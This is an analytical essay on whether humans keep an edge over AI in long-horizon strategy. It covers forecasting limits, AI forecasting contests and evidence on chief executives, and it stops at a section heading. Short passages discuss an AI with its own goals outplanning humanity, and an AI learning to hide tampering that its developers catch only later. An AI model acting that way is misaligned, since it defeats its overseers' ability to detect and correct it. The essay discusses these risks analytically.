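# Will long-horizon strategic judgment stay a human comparative advantage over AI agents?

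## The claim and what would count as a human edge

Strategic judgment means choosing goals and plans that nobody can confidently evaluate until they have been carried out. A board exercises it when it takes a company into a new market, as does a government when it tries to raise national income over a generation. Most skilled work can be checked sooner. For example, a programmer can run tests on a program, and a referee can look for gaps in a proof. AI systems do much better at this kind of work than at work that is harder to check. If people keep making strategic decisions, it could be because they make them better than AI does, because they still improve on what an AI would decide alone, or only because the AI's time is more valuable on other work.

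*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, gave an early and unusually definite answer. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science over the next few decades, but to gain little advantage over them at setting long-term strategy. Opinion in the industry may since have moved the other way. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), an article in The Harvard Crimson, reported a lecture by Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people share an intuition that this is inevitable. Barak and Edelman's essay offers checkable reasons for doubting that intuition.

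### The engineer, the adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman respond to what they call the loss-of-control scenario, in which an AI with goals of its own outplans humanity as a chess engine outplans a grandmaster. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a system far superior to all present-day people across many fields, and that some AI will be able to plan over years. But they argue that people facing such a system will have AI tools too, so the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals. The AI wins decisively only if there are several key domains in which no AI without long-term goals is powerful.

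The claim then depends on where short-term goals end. In the essay's sense, a short-term goal yields a product that others can evaluate on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a scientific paper or the design of a bridge. Designing a bridge counts as short-term even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. Choosing stocks to maximise next week's return is also short-term. A plan to maximise a company's market value over the next decade is long-term, because no one can test in advance whether the plan is good. Barak and Edelman add that long-term goals involve planning over long periods, with high complexity and many people or other agents.

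They imagine AI in three jobs. An AI engineer works towards an objective that someone else has set. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision, perhaps recommends one, and explains the recommendation in terms of a measure that people understand. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People then decide, and judge the results. An AI chief executive chooses the whole strategy. They have in mind a strategy that has no short explanation, does not advance by measurable steps, and works only if the company follows it to the end. They compare it to a chess program's decision to give up its queen because it has a reply to every possible move, and to every move after that. The only full justification is an enormous tree of moves, so the company's board would have to follow the AI blindly.

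The test case is a competition between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a fully automated firm in which AI also sets the strategy. Barak and Edelman predict that an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer, at least one without AI tools, while the AI chief executive's advantage over a human one "will be much more muted, if any". In the discussion that followed, Barak clarified that they were claiming only that an AI chief executive would not outclass people as chess engines do, not that it would be worse than a person.

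An AI could run a company by ordinary, explicable strategies, but choose them somewhat better or revise them much faster than a human would. The essay's set-up leaves out this case. Its AI chief executive plays inscrutable long games, and it is easy to doubt that such games would succeed in a disorderly world. The essay also considers an AI with superhuman "gut feeling". It doesn't rule this out, but says there is no evidence for it in deep learning's successes up to 2022.

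Two of their arguments matter most for strategy. One is that being better at processing information helps less as the horizon lengthens. In their view, the world is too unpredictable for even the most sophisticated forecaster to beat a simple rule of thumb beyond some point, as with the weather.

The other concerns training, particularly reinforcement learning, which teaches a system by trial and error. A reward signal scores the outcome of the system's actions, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. When the reward arrives only at the end, as it does for winning a game, the training procedure also has to determine which of many earlier actions deserve credit, a problem called credit assignment. Barak and Edelman note that if each step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of getting any useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A company's decision to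 merge also can't be replayed with a different choice, as a move in a game can.

### Three claims under one name

According to the essay, AI would not have a "competitive advantage" in long-term planning. In business, that phrase means whatever lets a firm beat its rivals. Readers easily confuse it with comparative advantage, a different term from economics. The essay's statement can be read as at least three different claims.

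A person has an *absolute edge* if they decide better than the AI does, and *added value* if they and the AI together decide better than the AI alone. Someone who is right less often than the AI may still add value by catching some of its mistakes, provided that the two go wrong in different cases and the person can tell which cases those are. The *comparative advantage* in a task belongs to whichever of them gives up less other work to do it, even if that one is worse at the task.

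Suppose an AI can finish 100 engineering jobs or devise 10 strategies in an hour, while a person can finish one job or devise half a strategy. Suppose also that all the strategies are equally good.

| | Engineering jobs per hour | Strategies per hour | What one strategy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 jobs |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 jobs |
| AI after improving at strategy | 100 | 300 | one third of a job |

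At first the AI is 20 times better than the person at strategy and 100 times better at engineering. The AI could finish ten engineering tasks in the time it takes to devise one strategy, while the person could finish only two in the time they take to devise one. So the person has the comparative advantage in strategy, and the firm gains if they do more of it. If the person moves an hour from engineering to strategy, the firm loses one finished task and gains half a strategy. The AI can then devise half a strategy less and finish five more tasks. The firm ends up with as many strategies as before and four more finished tasks.

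If the AI improves only at strategy and reaches 50 strategies an hour, it gives up two jobs for each strategy, the same as the person, and the person's comparative advantage disappears. At 300 an hour, the AI gives up only a third of a job per strategy, and the person should go back to engineering, even though nothing about the person has changed. Comparative advantage depends on the ratio between the AI's lead in strategy and its lead in engineering, so AI progress in strategy can remove the person's advantage there, and progress in engineering can restore it.

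The example also shows how little a comparative advantage guarantees. The example assumes that hours of AI work are scarce. If the firm can rent as many more hours as it likes for less than the person's wage, it has no reason to hire the person for either job. It also treats strategies as interchangeable, but a company usually follows one at a time and wants the best it can get, so ten mediocre plans can't replace a good one. When quality matters in this way, the firm has to consider absolute edge and added value again.

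If Barak and Edelman are right that AI's lead will be large in engineering and small in strategy, humans will have a comparative advantage in strategy. But that alone doesn't mean the human-led firm can keep up with its rival. For that, either its chief executive must add value or the AI's lead at strategy must be too small to matter commercially. Most of their argument supports the second possibility, near parity. Near parity would mean that a company loses little by keeping a person in charge, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to do so.

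They also think savvy boards would be unlikely to trust an AI chief executive blindly, given that people already disagree about how to evaluate human ones. Barak later went further, saying that an AI would have to be better than a person "by a huge margin" for people to accept it as leader of a company or country. He may be right, but his point is about trust. Distrust could keep people in office for years after they had stopped making the better decisions, and it would have little effect on a firm whose owners did not share it.

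### Working time and feedback delay

People call a task "long-horizon" because it has a long working time or a long feedback delay, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. Working time is how long someone must work to complete the task. Feedback delay is the calendar time between a decision and reliable evidence of whether it was good.

Andrew Wiles worked for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, but a mathematician can check a lemma soon after writing it down, and Barak has suggested that even Wiles must have divided the work into intermediate results. A chief executive, by contrast, may decide on an acquisition in an afternoon and wait five years to learn whether it was a mistake. Even then the evidence may be poor, since nobody sees what the company would have become without the acquisition. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about Jack Welch, whose record shows how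 hard it can be to tell success from failure in hindsight.

The most widely cited measure of AI progress on long tasks is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* explains that length here means the working time a person with the necessary expertise would need. A model with a horizon of one working week can therefore often finish what takes an expert a week, but this doesn't show how well it makes decisions whose results take a week to appear, let alone a decade.

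The choice of tasks widens the gap. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critique of the measure, objects that the benchmark includes only precisely specified tasks that a computer can check. METR (2026) acknowledges much of this, noting that its tasks differ from real work in how much background they require, how well defined they are and how messy they are. It adds that any task a computer can grade can also serve as an environment for reinforcement learning, and that developers train their models extensively in such environments. So the measure has followed AI's progress where feedback is fast, which is where Barak and Edelman expected progress.

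A rising time horizon still matters to strategy, because much of the work behind a strategic decision is ordinary work that takes hours or weeks, such as reading accounts, modelling a market, interviewing customers and drafting the alternatives. An AI that does all of this well has taken over most of the labour of strategy, even if the final choice remains just as hard to grade. Delayed feedback also handicaps people, since an executive who makes one large bet every few years sees very few clear results in a career. An argument for a human edge therefore has to show that people learn better than AI from distant outcomes, not just that AI learns from them badly.

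### Objections to the essay

On Barak's blog, one reader objected to the idea that scientists and engineers pursue short-term goals while chief executives pursue long-term ones. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Good software engineers plan an architecture long before they can know whether it will serve. Many companies aim at the next quarter, and many politicians at the next election. The objection shows that whole professions can't be sorted into short-term and long-term, but the underlying criterion still holds, because a finished proof can be checked in a way that a ten-year corporate plan can't. Strategic judgment also occurs inside science and software, in choosing which proof to attempt or which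 system to build, so if people have an edge in strategy, it should be visible there too.

The essay's evidence about human leaders drew more criticism. Barak and Edelman had used cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reasoned that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

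*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* drew objections when it was cross-posted to LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, replied that the data supported almost nothing, because executives are still unusually able people, experience matters to their performance, and companies do not select them perfectly. Another commenter cautioned that if a job demands charisma and luck as well as intelligence, its holders will have only moderately high intelligence scores on average, even if more intelligence always helps. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Edelman, posting as benedelman, conceded that this point "might be the weakest in the article" and called the shortage of good evidence a major source of his uncertainty. But he argued that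 even if a smarter chief executive would do better, advice from short-term AI might provide all of the benefit.

Another LessWrong commenter's answer to that fallback bears most directly on the two firms. The commenter supposed that Jeff Bezos might read a thousand pages of reports in a day, all of them summaries by other people. An AI running Amazon could take in the company's raw data, which the commenter roughly estimated at 30 million times as much information in the same time, and might notice patterns that no summary preserves. If the human-led firm gives this work to short-term AIs, either they condense their findings into something a person can read, which brings back the bottleneck, or their combined analysis already determines the strategy and leaves the person at the top nothing to decide. Barak and Edelman can answer this objection only if the extra information makes little difference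 to the quality of the final choice. That may be true for some decisions, but the essay does not establish it.

A third dispute was about unpredictability. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, argued that the authors had misapplied chaos theory, whose standard results concern systems that move within fixed bounds and eventually forget where they started. Wealth and technology have no bounds on any scale that matters yet, so an early lead can persist and grow. Barak answered that one can separate the predictable part of the future from the noise, and that simple rules capture the predictable part about as well as complex ones. Another commenter thought accuracy was the wrong measure, because in a contest it may be enough to be one step ahead. An army that can forecast the weather one day further than its enemy has an important advantage, even if both forecasts become guesswork soon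 afterwards. This is a problem for an argument about firms, which also compete. Even if foresight has diminishing returns, having slightly more of it than a rival can bring large gains.

Christiano's most important disagreement was about where long-term goals come from. He thought an AI trained on short tasks might still acquire them. For instance, if its developers kept penalising tampering that they discovered only much later, it might learn to avoid whatever they would eventually catch. Such an AI need not plan better than people do, so this point matters more for loss of control than for who should set a firm's strategy. He granted Barak that AI will be worse at complex skills that trainers can evaluate only over long horizons, but he doubted that planning depends much on such skills, because he saw most planning as short-horizon thinking applied to long-horizon questions. A model trained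 only to predict the next word of human writing already captures reasonably well how events unfold over years, because the writing describes them. It might therefore give sound strategic advice without ever having been rewarded for outcomes ten years later. He nonetheless agreed with part of the conclusion, expecting that short, well-defined decisions would tend to be AI's comparative advantage and that people could remain competitive for longer on "big-picture questions". He did not say how much longer, or claim that it would be permanent.

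### What Barak has said since

Barak later joined OpenAI and has continued to write about AI in a personal capacity. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted "AGI level" technical capabilities, meaning AI of roughly human generality, within two to four years, and superhuman performance on a growing number of dimensions over a similar period. He suspected that the economic effects would take significantly longer. He did not return to the question of an AI chief executive, but he wrote that AIs should follow rules, and that people should write the rules and decide when to change or break them. This view about who ought to decide would hold even if AI decided better, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the 2022 prediction.

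His *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) is more relevant to the prediction. Barak followed METR's trend and assumed for simplicity that time horizons double every six months. He was sure that models face a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to real work, but he was not convinced that it slows the trend. It may just multiply the horizon by some constant below one. If so, a tax that cut the horizon to a quarter of its benchmark value would delay AI by only two doublings, or one year.

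He also raised a possibility that fits poorly with the 2022 essay. People need sleep and share work with colleagues, so they break large undertakings into pieces that last a day, a week or a quarter. An AI that can handle pieces above a certain size might be able to simulate any combination of people working for any length of time. It could then stand in for a board and its chief executive as well as their engineers, and people would lose any absolute edge they had. The weaker prediction of near parity might still hold, because a simulated board would have to wait as long as a real one to learn whether its strategy had worked.

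Barak came closest to discussing the wait for results when he wrote about data. He wrote that progress would slow down if models had to run experiments or act in the world to improve. In November 2025 he saw no such slowdown, and he pointed to METR's results, which if anything showed progress speeding up. Early in 2026 he still described capabilities as improving exponentially. But METR's tasks are graded almost immediately, so models could have severe difficulty learning from results that take years to arrive without it showing up in METR's results.

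## Does greater skill help less the further ahead one looks?

A weather forecast for tomorrow is far better than a guess based on the time of year, but a forecast for a particular day two months from now is hardly better than that guess, however powerful the computer. Barak and Edelman apply this comparison to macroeconomic forecasting and to the consequences of large decisions in general. If they are right, an AI chief executive's superior analysis would help a great deal with the next month but very little with the next decade.

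The mathematics behind this argument is sound for chaotic systems. It is less clear how closely a company's future resembles such a system, or how much of strategy depends on prediction.

### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster knows the present state of the system with an error e0. After a time t, the error has grown to

e(t) = e0·exp(λt),

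where λ is the rate at which the system amplifies errors. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until e(t) reaches Δ. Solving for the time gives the usable range:

T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/e0).

Forecast range depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so large improvements in knowledge extend it only modestly. Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A starting measurement ten times as precise then adds about 6.6 days, and one a thousand times as precise adds about 20. To see a hundred days ahead instead of ten, a forecaster would have to shrink the starting error by a factor of about 35 trillion. More computing power can remove the flaws in the forecaster's model, but it can't lower λ, which is a property of the system.

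In practice, T depends on how fast errors double. If errors about an industry doubled only once a year, information ten times as precise would extend the usable range by 3.3 years, which is long enough to matter to someone deciding whether to build a factory. Barak and Edelman give no doubling time for companies or countries. They add in a footnote that they use "chaotic" to mean only that such systems are sensitive to small differences at the start, not in its full technical sense. The formula supports their claim of diminishing returns, but a board couldn't use it to work out whether the returns run out after six months or after fifteen years.

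Real weather may be harder to predict than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems. Finer measurements therefore leave errors that grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If one improvement adds six days, the next might add three and the one after that a day and a half. If the gains kept halving, the total would never reach twelve days.

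### What better weather forecasts have gained

The record of weather forecasting looks much as this theory predicts. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast had become as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. That improvement took new satellites and enormous growth in computing. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used leading global models to estimate that day-to-day weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. They calculated that reducing present-day errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend its range by up to five days.

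AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, have since made forecasts more accurate with much less computing. GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues (2023) described in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading European single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast gives a range of possible outcomes up to 15 days ahead, and Price and colleagues (2024) reported that it beat the European equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In June 2025 Google DeepMind said that its newest cyclone model predicted a storm's position five days ahead about as accurately as the European system did three and a half days ahead. That extra day and a half is very valuable to anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast, but it is a small increase in how far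 ahead forecasters can see.

The two-week limit may be too short. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. A working forecaster couldn't make these adjustments, because they require knowing the later weather. The same starting conditions reduced another AI model's error by at most 21%, so much of the improvement came from correcting for GraphCast's peculiarities. AI models also may not be good tools for measuring the limit. Selz and Craig (2023) found that the one they tested failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

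Weather forecasting gives little reason to expect a human advantage at long range. Up to about two weeks ahead, computers forecast better than any meteorologist working by hand. Beyond that, the best forecast for a particular day is the seasonal average, which a computer can also look up.

Those averages also show that a system's broad pattern can be predictable even when its details are not. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The same is true of some strategic questions. A pension company can't foresee next year's share prices, but it can estimate fairly well how many customers will reach retirement age in 2040, since they are all alive now.

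### Tetlock's experts

Politics and business have no equations like those for the atmosphere, so the evidence on human affairs comes from collecting forecasts and waiting to see whether they come true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this on the largest scale. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the work to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected geopolitical analysts could not agree on how the cold war was going, let alone what would come next.

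Tetlock gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did little better than well-informed people outside their field. Experts who fitted everything into one big theory did particularly badly on long-range questions about their own subject. Accuracy fell towards chance when forecasts looked around five years ahead.

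Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, in which Tetlock's team found that a small group of amateurs was consistently better than everyone else. He called the top 2% superforecasters. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, they were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary forecasters were at 100. So greater skill can considerably extend how far ahead forecasts are useful, at least within the first year, where nearly all the tournament's questions fell. Tetlock and Gardner remained sceptical about longer periods and saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious.

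Barak and Edelman quote one of Tetlock's rules for aspiring superforecasters, which is to concentrate on the "Goldilocks zone" between questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can. They take this as evidence that effort and intelligence help only within a limited range. That is a fair reading, but the edges of the zone depend on the forecaster. A question 300 days out was too hard for most of the tournament's entrants but manageable for the best. We can't infer from the rule where the edge would be for a forecaster much better than any person.

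A later study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts were about rare changes, namely which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time ranges on subjects where expertise gave no advantage even at short range.

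This is some of the best evidence on long-range judgment, though it rests on few events, because few countries build a bomb in any quarter-century. It suggests that how far ahead knowledge remains useful depends on the subject. A nuclear programme takes many years and needs special materials and a government with a motive, and an expert can see which countries meet these requirements. Similarly, an expert might forecast the supply of advanced chips in 2032 fairly well, because chip factories take years to build, but have no idea which consumer app will be popular then. Where such expert knowledge helps, an AI that has absorbed more of it than any specialist might also have a long-range advantage.

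### The forecasting contests of 2026

Until recently AI could not match good human forecasters at any range. In 2026 the best systems caught up with them on short-range questions.

A forecaster's raw success rate means little, because someone who predicts only that the sun will rise tomorrow will always be right. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) explains that contests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series of contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. In the spring 2026 season, the two teams had 99 scored questions in common. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had written.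 To avoid choosing bots that had just been lucky, Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. The table gives the professionals' average lead in each season, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts the lead into probabilities.

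| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | If professionals gave the true outcome 50%, bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is too small to show that either team was better, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time by chance. Individual professionals still did well. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

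The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines. An AI system came third in the spring of 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In the summer season, a bot was leading on 20 August, with people second and third, and AI systems finished first and second, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). De Neufville works with the company behind the system that came third, but he is cautious about such results and compares them to exhibition matches. He had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind.

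AI systems have also matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some of its questions come from regular data series such as share prices. Others, the market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often need judgment about one-off events. By July 2026 a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions, the first named system to do so. The institute claimed only parity because the margins of error overlap. It also acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

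*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the people in ForecastBench worked largely alone in a single session two years earlier, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. This is a good objection to ForecastBench, but it is much weaker against the Metaculus series, where the professionals were answering new questions and could talk to each other. Good Judgment cites that series as evidence for its view, saying that professionals had led by a large margin, but the spring and summer results no longer support that claim.

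Another of Good Judgment's objections, which matters more for strategy, is that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, may have done little more than copy market prices. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been given. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market-based trackers and matched the market but did not beat it. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a rate cut a probability of 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90 for a time. One correct call at 100% proves little, and interest-rate decisions are a narrow subject. But a company rarely profits from knowing what its competitors already believe. If AI forecasts are accurate mainly because they track the consensus, they will be least useful when a company is considering whether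 to bet against it.

### Four months ahead

These contests measure forecasting of the near future. The spring questions in the Metaculus series all resolved between January and May 2026. Typical ones asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The Metaculus Cup has a similar range, with an autumn season that runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 and adds new questions every week (Metaculus, 2026). A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters.

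By Barak and Edelman's standard, these are short-term tasks, and in 2022 they already expected AI to do well at tasks that people can grade soon afterwards. The results are therefore consistent with their view, but they don't confirm that an AI's advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because the best bots are only now catching up with the best people on these questions and have no clear advantage yet. Measuring the effect would require asking people and AI systems the same questions one month, one year and five years ahead, and comparing how each group's lead over a simple rule changed.

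The contests also give reason to expect less difference between the two imagined firms, because an AI adviser can supply a four-month forecast and a person can track how often the adviser is right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. If this is right, a human-led firm will soon have forecasts as good as its automated rival's for the price of a subscription.

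Strategy also needs conditional forecasts. A manager considering a price cut wants to know what will happen if the company cuts its prices, compared with what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before he wrote. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

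Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies often cut prices because they are already losing customers, so a forecaster might rightly predict that a company that cuts its prices will probably lose market share, even though the cut itself would help. A manager needs to know what the cut would cause. Alexander suggests that AI could get closer to an answer by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people to forecast but easy for a machine. The institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference that makes.

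De Neufville also thinks that a bare probability is of limited use to decision-makers, who need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. But he now considers human judgment less important to forecasting than he used to. People often rely on judgment because the proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. This is a good explanation of why AI caught up on quarterly questions, where someone only has to read existing election returns or delivery figures. For a question about 2036, much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet, so faster research can't find it.

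AI itself may be the hardest thing for a strategist to predict, and any ten-year plan a company makes in 2026 depends partly on how capable and cheap AI will become. Alexander says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one.

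### Swedish test scores and the effect of chief executives

Barak and Edelman's other evidence for diminishing returns is Swedish army test scores from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) by Dal Bó and colleagues. The tests grade men from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, while doctors averaged 7.4.

The scale can't support the strongest version of their inference, because they were looking for leaders around three standard deviations above the mean, and the highest possible score, 9, is only two above it. The average could not have reached that level however able Sweden's chief executives were. The average of 6.7 does still show that plenty of executives score below the top grade.

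The same table also contains a pattern that suggests the opposite. Chief executives averaged 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 at firms with 25 to 249, and 6.7 at the largest firms. Members of parliament scored higher than mayors. Leaders of larger organisations thus scored higher, and larger organisations involve more people and usually longer plans, which is what Barak and Edelman mean by a long horizon. The heads of the largest firms scored almost as high as lawyers and judges (6.8), whom Barak and Edelman count among the professions with a shorter horizon.

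In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the same army tests for over a million men to study cognitive ability together with height and an interviewer's assessment of traits such as persistence and emotional stability. At the largest companies, chief executives had about the same cognitive ability as doctors and scored about half a standard deviation higher on the other two measures. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for the combination. This fits the objection, already raised on LessWrong, that a job requiring several qualities will go to people who aren't extreme in any one of them. It also gives Barak and Edelman some support, since measured ability alone wasn't enough to make someone a chief executive. Far more managers had equally good combinations of traits and never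 got the top job.

They argue against the suggestion that companies are simply choosing chief executives badly. Large companies pay their chief executives very well, so if more intelligent ones produced noticeably better results, companies would presumably have found out and hired them. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a board can learn only from the results it sees. If a strategy's results take years to appear and depend on luck, a board could go on undervaluing intelligence for a long time. The difficulty of judging long-range decisions is central to their case, but it also weakens this argument.

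It would be more useful to know how much difference a chief executive makes, because if no leader could do much better than another, an AI couldn't either. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed managers who moved between American companies and found that their habits in investment, borrowing and acquisitions tended to move with them, as did some differences in profits. But companies don't change leaders at random. A board that wants to expand will probably hire someone known for expanding, so the new policy is partly the board's. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) looked at departures the company had not chosen, such as deaths and illnesses, and did not find unusually large changes in policy afterwards. This casts doubt on the idea of a personal style.

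In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided the problem of who gets hired by studying Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalized. They found that profits and investment suffered, and that the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. The damage was greater in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff. This is good evidence that chief executives matter, but an absence of days or weeks mostly interrupts meetings, negotiations and quick decisions, so its effects can't show how good the executive was at choosing a direction for the next decade.

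Together, these studies leave open the possibility of better leaders than companies have now. If replacing or losing one leader changes a company's profits, then leaders still differ in their effect on profits, even though the future is hard to predict. Some of the possible improvement may be in work that AI does badly, such as reassuring anxious employees, and some in work that an AI could do faster than any person. We can't work out how much is in each from the test scores of 18-year-old conscripts.

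### Doing well without seeing far

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about prediction and nobody can forecast usefully beyond a year or two, a firm may still beat its rivals through better strategy, because a strategist can change course.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed pushes can hold a chaotic system close to a chosen path, even though nobody could predict where it would go if left alone. The sensitivity to small disturbances that makes the system hard to forecast also allows small pushes to steer it. The controller has to act before the errors grow too large. If errors double every two days, they grow about 1.4 times between daily corrections, but sixteenfold between corrections made every eight days.

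A company is much harder to control than a laboratory system, but delay does similar harm in both. An automated firm that reviews its prices, suppliers and product plans every night could outperform a human-led firm that waits for a monthly executive meeting, even if it predicts the future no better. The human-led firm can delegate many of these corrections to its AI staff. The more it delegates, the less it loses through delay and the fewer decisions its chief executive makes.

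A company can also prepare for several futures instead of predicting one. Suppose a new factory will earn £100 million if demand is high and lose £80 million if it is low, and nobody can say which is more likely. Building it at once is worth £10 million on average. If the company first spends £10 million on a pilot that reveals the demand, and builds only if demand is high, the average rises to £40 million, even though no one's forecast has improved. Both imagined firms could run the pilot, so an automated firm would gain an advantage only if it thought of better pilots, ran more of them or acted on the results sooner.

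Small advantages can add up if a firm uses them often. Suppose each good decision raises a company's value by 2% and each bad one lowers it by 2%. One firm is right half the time and the other 55% of the time. If each makes one decision a week for ten years, the better firm will typically end up worth about 2.8 times as much as its rival. If each makes only five decisions, it will typically end up worth about 1% more. Bigger stakes would widen the gap, but with so few decisions, luck would usually decide which firm came out ahead.

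That difference in frequency favours Barak and Edelman. A firm that makes hundreds of decisions and quickly sees the results is doing something close to short-term work, where they concede that AI will be strong. Their claim is safest for rare commitments that are hard to reverse, such as a merger or a nuclear power station, because the company can't adjust as it goes and has to rely on a view of the distant future. The share of strategy that consists of such commitments will differ greatly between a software company and an electricity supplier. AI may also change that share, if cheaper engineering lets companies test ideas that they once had to commit to untested.

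Even for those commitments, unpredictability gives people no advantage over AI. If the best method is a rule of thumb, such as assuming that most mergers will disappoint, an AI can apply it as well as a chief executive can, and perhaps more consistently. Unpredictability may be a reason to expect that an automated firm would gain little by having AI choose its mergers, but it is not a reason to expect that the firm would lose anything.

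## Why learning from distant results is hard

Even if neither people nor AI can see far ahead, one may learn more than the other from results that take years to arrive. Barak and Edelman's argument about credit assignment is a reason to expect AI to do badly at this.

### The arithmetic of a delayed reward

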